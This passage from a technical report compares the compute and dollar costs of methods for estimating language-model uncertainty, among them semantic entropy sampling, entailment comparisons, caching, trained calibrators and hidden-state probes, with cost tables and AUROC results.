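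A stated confidence of ten tokens adds $0.40 per thousand questions in both cases. Asking for it in a separate call can cost far more on hard problems, because the user can't send the hidden reasoning back and the model may work through the whole problem again.

Each further sample also improves the estimate less than the one before. If the model gives its main answer 70% of the time, the standard error of the agreement share is 0.20 with five samples, 0.14 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty doubles the cost but reduces the error by less than a third.

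Checking the answer against a cheaper model costs less than sampling. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so calling it once on each of the thousand hard problems would cost $81 if it used as many tokens.

### The cost of comparing answers

Comparing every pair of $M$ answers in both directions takes $M(M-1)$ entailment judgements. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each existing group takes fewer, unless every answer is different.

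| Answers | Every pair | First members, all answers agree | First members, all answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| 20 | 380 | 38 | 380 |

In the earlier example with groups of seven, two and one, grouping the answers takes between 22 and 46 judgements. It takes the fewest when the largest group forms first, because most answers then match the first group they are compared with. Under the strict rule, a program can also skip the second direction when the first shows no entailment. Methods based on graded similarity need all 90 judgements. The number of embeddings grows only in proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers need ten embeddings, and comparing those takes almost no computation.

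With short answers, the choice of entailment model determines whether the samples or the entailment judgements cost more. A small model such as DeBERTa can run on the user's own machine. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If each judgement takes 150 input tokens and five output tokens, 90 judgements cost about $0.0016, or 3% of the $0.048 for ten samples. If GPT-6.2 Astra makes the judgements instead and uses 100 output tokens for each, 90 judgements cost $0.47, nearly ten times as much as the samples, and even the minimum of 18 would cost twice as much.

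Long answers make comparisons more expensive because the entailment model reads each answer many times. With ten answers of 1,000 tokens each, 90 judgements require 180,000 input tokens. Reading them costs about $0.02 with GPT-6 Luna and $1.44 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about $0.41 for the samples.

Checking a long answer claim by claim costs more. Farquhar and colleagues' test on biographies needed 2,700 new answers for 21 people, or about 130 per biography. At the short question's price per answer, checking one biography costs $0.62, while writing a 300-token biography costs just over a cent. The $0.62 doesn't include writing the questions or comparing the answers.

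When a model reasons at length before a short answer, sampling accounts for nearly all of the cost. Ten samples of the hard problem cost $3.24, while 90 judgements by GPT-6 Luna still cost $0.0016. The user can therefore afford a better entailment model, and can save money only by drawing fewer samples or making the model reason less.

### Caching, batches and delay

Providers can store a prompt they have already processed and charge less when a later request reuses it. Reading stored input costs 2.5% of the normal input price on Claude Fable 5.2 and 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The discount doesn't apply to output, so it barely changes the cost of the hard problem, where input is only about 1% of the total.

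Caching matters much more for questions about long documents. Suppose a user asks GPT-6.2 Astra a question about a 20,000-token contract and gets a 100-token answer. Ten extra samples cost $1.64 without caching and $0.16 with it. The cached total includes a $0.04 surcharge for storing the prompt on the first call, after which processing the contract costs $0.008 per call.

Only later requests can reuse the stored prompt, so the user has to send one request before the other ten. If the user alters the contract for each sample, as Pedapati and colleagues did with their passages, they lose most of the discount because the stored text no longer matches.

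OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all halve their prices for batched requests, which they process when they have capacity. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, users can combine this discount with caching. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. These discounts suit a company that checks each day's answers overnight, but not a chatbot whose user is waiting for a reply.

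Parallel calls reduce the delay without reducing the cost. Ten samples sent together take as long as the slowest of them. If one response in ten takes more than a minute, a batch of ten will take more than a minute 65% of the time. A system can hide some of this delay by showing the first answer immediately and adding the confidence later. A call that asks the model to assess its answer has to wait for that answer, so the two can't run in parallel.

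### Sampling or training a calibrator

APRICOT's original calibrators were each trained on 12,000 answers, which takes as many target-model calls as drawing ten extra samples for each of 1,200 questions. Beyond 1,200 questions, the calibrator needs fewer of these calls than sampling does. The training answers aren't needed immediately, so the user can collect them in batches at half price. If the alternative is live sampling at full price, the calibrator breaks even on target-model calls after 600 questions.

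Labels can raise the cost again. If a person earning $30 an hour takes a minute to mark an answer, each label costs $0.50. A judge model with the same token prices as GPT-6.2 Astra might use 300 input and 100 output tokens per label, which would cost $0.0064. The table shows how many questions the user must assess before the calibrator becomes cheaper than ten live samples per question.

| Costs included | Short questions | Hard problems |
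|---|---|---|
| 12,000 answers at the standard price | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 12,000 answers at the batch price | 600 | 600 |
| Batch answers and labels from a judge model | 2,200 | about 620 |
| Batch answers and labels from people | 125,600 | about 2,450 |

Human labelling costs $6,000, while collecting the answers to the short questions costs only $29. A calibrator for short questions therefore recovers its cost quickly only if a judge model does most of the labelling. On hard problems, the samples are so expensive that a calibrator recovers the cost of even human labels after about 2,450 questions.

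The break-even calculation starts again whenever the target model changes. If the model changes every three months, a calibrator for short questions has to assess about 1,400 questions a day to break even with human labels, or about 24 with labels from a judge model. Retraining can be much cheaper if the existing calibrator still ranks the new model's answers well, since about 100 labels were enough to recalibrate Pinocchio on new models.

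The comparison also slightly overstates the calibrator's disadvantage, because sampling needs some labels too, for testing and recalibration. But few users would collect 12,000 labels for those purposes. Once trained, a classifier takes almost no compute to run compared with generating an answer, as Mbacke and colleagues point out for theirs.

### Measured overheads and savings

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the most common estimate of how much computation semantic entropy requires, five to ten times as much as ordinary use. This figure is the usual number of samples, not a measured running time, and it leaves out the entailment model and any separate main answer. Answer format can matter almost as much, since asking for a full sentence instead of the briefest possible answer led to about six times as many tokens.

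Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, counted the tokens that different methods used. They sort methods into four classes, depending on whether a method needs several answers, one answer, part of an answer, or only the question. The table shows the average number of tokens per question for two small open models on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, and emrQA, which asks about medical records.

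| Target model and dataset | Semantic entropy | One full answer | One answer, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B, NewsQA | 209.7 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 4 4B, emrQA | 216.1 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, CoQA | 195.9 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, emrQA | 430.2 | 43.3 | 38.2 |

The sampling method used about ten times as many tokens as a single answer. The early-stopping method, Logit Magnitude, computes a score for each token from the size of the model's largest logits and keeps the highest scores. It stops generating once no new token has scored high enough to join them for a set number of steps. The uncertainty score is the average of the scores it kept.

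Stopping early saved 12% to 25% of the tokens and barely changed the ranking. For Qwen3.5 4B on NewsQA, AUROC was 0.750 with early stopping and 0.751 without it. Semantic entropy did slightly better on NewsQA, at 0.761, but much worse on emrQA, at 0.667 against 0.770. Logit Magnitude failed with Llama 3 on emrQA, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits.

Early stopping saves tokens only when the system rejects an answer partway through, because a user who wants the answer has to let the model finish. Logit Magnitude also needs the raw logits, so users of a text-only interface can't run it.

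Drawing fewer samples is the only saving available to everyone, and adaptive sampling can set the number for each question. But the evidence on using few samples comes mainly from short answers by models that don't reason first. Samples from reasoning models cost the most, and it is unclear how few are enough. Going from ten extra samples to two would save $2.59 on each hard problem, so testing whether fewer samples are enough on a few hundred questions could pay for itself.

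### Avoiding samples by looking inside the model

Two methods learn to use the target model's internal activity to predict the result of sampling. Providers of closed models don't give access to this activity, so outsiders can use these methods only on open models.

Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether semantic entropy is high or low from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token. To make the training labels, they sampled ten answers to each question, calculated the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the threshold that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible.

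In use, the probe needs only one response, or none if it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question. It therefore adds almost no computation, and training it requires no correctness labels. The probes generalised better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but they did not match full sampling. They output the probability that the entropy is high, not that the answer is right.

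Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, predict the whole distribution of answers instead of one number. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and converted them into embeddings. A small network then learned to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, where the answers' embeddings would lie. It describes this distribution as a mixture of bell curves with density $q(z)$ at each point $z$, and measures its spread with a form of entropy that has an exact formula for such mixtures:

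$$H_2 = -\ln \int q(z)^2\,dz$$

The density $q$ can also score a particular answer, since the model is unlikely to give an answer whose embedding lies where $q$ is low. Training took 128,000 sampled answers, but comparing them required only one embedding each. Comparing every pair of 32 answers in both directions with an entailment model would take 992 judgements per question.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The MMLU questions were limited to those that make sense without their answer options.

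| Method | Cost at the time of use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 samples and entailment judgements | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 32 samples | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Self-distillation | One pass through the model | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Semantic entropy probe | One pass through the model | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | One pass through the model | 0.771 | 0.679 |

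Self-distillation came close to the sampled spread it was trained to imitate, but that spread was a weak signal on TriviaQA. The probe trained on correctness labels did better than the semantic entropy probe on both datasets. Kossen and colleagues found that the semantic entropy probe did better on new tasks. The two results are compatible because the test questions here came from the same datasets as the training questions.

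A provider could run such a probe itself and return the score with each answer. That would cost much less than having every customer draw ten samples.

A third method, MetaUE from Zhu and colleagues, is closer to what an outsider can use. An embedding model encodes only the question, and a small network predicts the Logit Magnitude score from the embedding. This version requires logits for training but not for use. The network can instead learn from correctness labels, which any user can collect, and this worked best in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Like a version of APRICOT given only the question, MetaUE can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

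### Is the expense justified?

Semantic entropy costs several times as much as using a model directly, according to the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of AI*, which describes the extra cost as clearly justified when accuracy matters most. It quotes Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the 2024 semantic entropy study, who argued that where reliability matters, "computing semantic uncertainty is a small price to pay".

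The paper on semantic entropy probes, which Gal also co-wrote, calls the same cost a major hurdle to adoption that may restrict the method to the most critical uses. The two positions are compatible, since the cost can be justified for legal or medical questions but not for a general chatbot. Phillips and colleagues are more concerned about delay, and consider sampling too slow for agents that call a model many times to complete a task. An agent that took ten extra samples at each of 50 steps would make 500 extra calls. But they also note that one early error can ruin everything that follows, which is a reason to spend more on checking some steps.

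A user can judge whether sampling is worth the cost by calculating the cost per error caught. In Arana and colleagues' test, drawing five answers instead of one and flagging any disagreement caught 61 wrong answers in 520 cases. At the prices above, the four extra answers would cost about $0.16 per error caught on short questions and $11 on hard problems. Someone would also have to check about 1.6 flagged answers for each error caught.

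The price per error caught rises as models improve, because there are fewer errors to find. If a model gets only 5% of hard problems wrong and disagreement still reveals 60% of those errors, catching each one costs $43. That is a reasonable price for catching a wrong drug dose, but too high for a bad film recommendation.

Sampling cannot catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confident and systematic. A user worried about such errors would do better to spend money on a different model or on labelled answers than on more samples.

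### The methods side by side

The table gives typical numbers from the main studies of each method. The labels column counts only the correctness labels a method needs to produce its output. Turning a score into a probability requires more labels.

A change of language can affect any method that relies on an auxiliary model. For example, an entailment model trained mostly on English may fail to recognise equivalent answers in Finnish, which would make every answer look uncertain. A calibrator trained on English questions may not recognise which Finnish questions are hard.

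| Method | Extra calls to the target model | Auxiliary models | Labels | Output | What can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0, or 1 if asked separately | None | None | Probability, often too high | New target model, topic, language or prompt wording |
| Agreement share | 10 | Entailment model, or none for answers that a program can match | None | Number from 0 to 1, calibrated only for some models | New target model or topic, weak entailment model, new language |
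| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | Entailment model | None | Score | Weak entailment model, new language; a new target model needs a new threshold |
| Eigenvalue score, kernel language entropy | 10 to 20 | Entailment model for every pair | None | Score | As for semantic entropy |
| BSDetector | 7 | Entailment model | None | Number from 0 to 1, calibration untested | Weak entailment model, or a task that needs different weights |
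| Rewording the question | 10 | Model that rewrites the question | None | Number from 0 to 1 | Rewordings that change the question's meaning, new target model |
| Comparison with a second model | 0, plus 1 to the second model | Second language model | None, but some to estimate shared errors | Agreement or disagreement | Errors that both models make |
| APRICOT | 0 | Embedding model for training, trained calibrator | 12,000 | Probability | New target model, topic or language; weak embedding model |
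| Pinocchio | 0 | Trained calibrator | About 32,000, then 100 for each new target model | Probability | New kinds of error, questions or language |
| CalibFormer with sampled labels | 180 for the first question, then 20 | Trained calibrator | Training tasks, then 8 examples in the prompt | Probability | Open-ended answers |
| Classifier on altered prompts | 25 | Model for grouping answers, trained classifier | 250 to 1,000 | Probability | New dataset or language; a new target model may need recalibration |
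| Classifier on scores and past results | 0 or 20 | Embedding model, trained classifier, and an entailment model if sampling | A training set and a reference set | Probability | New target model, topic or language; weak embedding model |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0, but needs internal activity | Trained probe | None | Score | New target model |
| Semantic self-distillation | 0, but needs internal activity | Embedding model, trained network | None | Score | New target model, weak embedding model |
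| Logit Magnitude | 0, but needs logits | None | None | Score | Target model with poorly calibrated logits |
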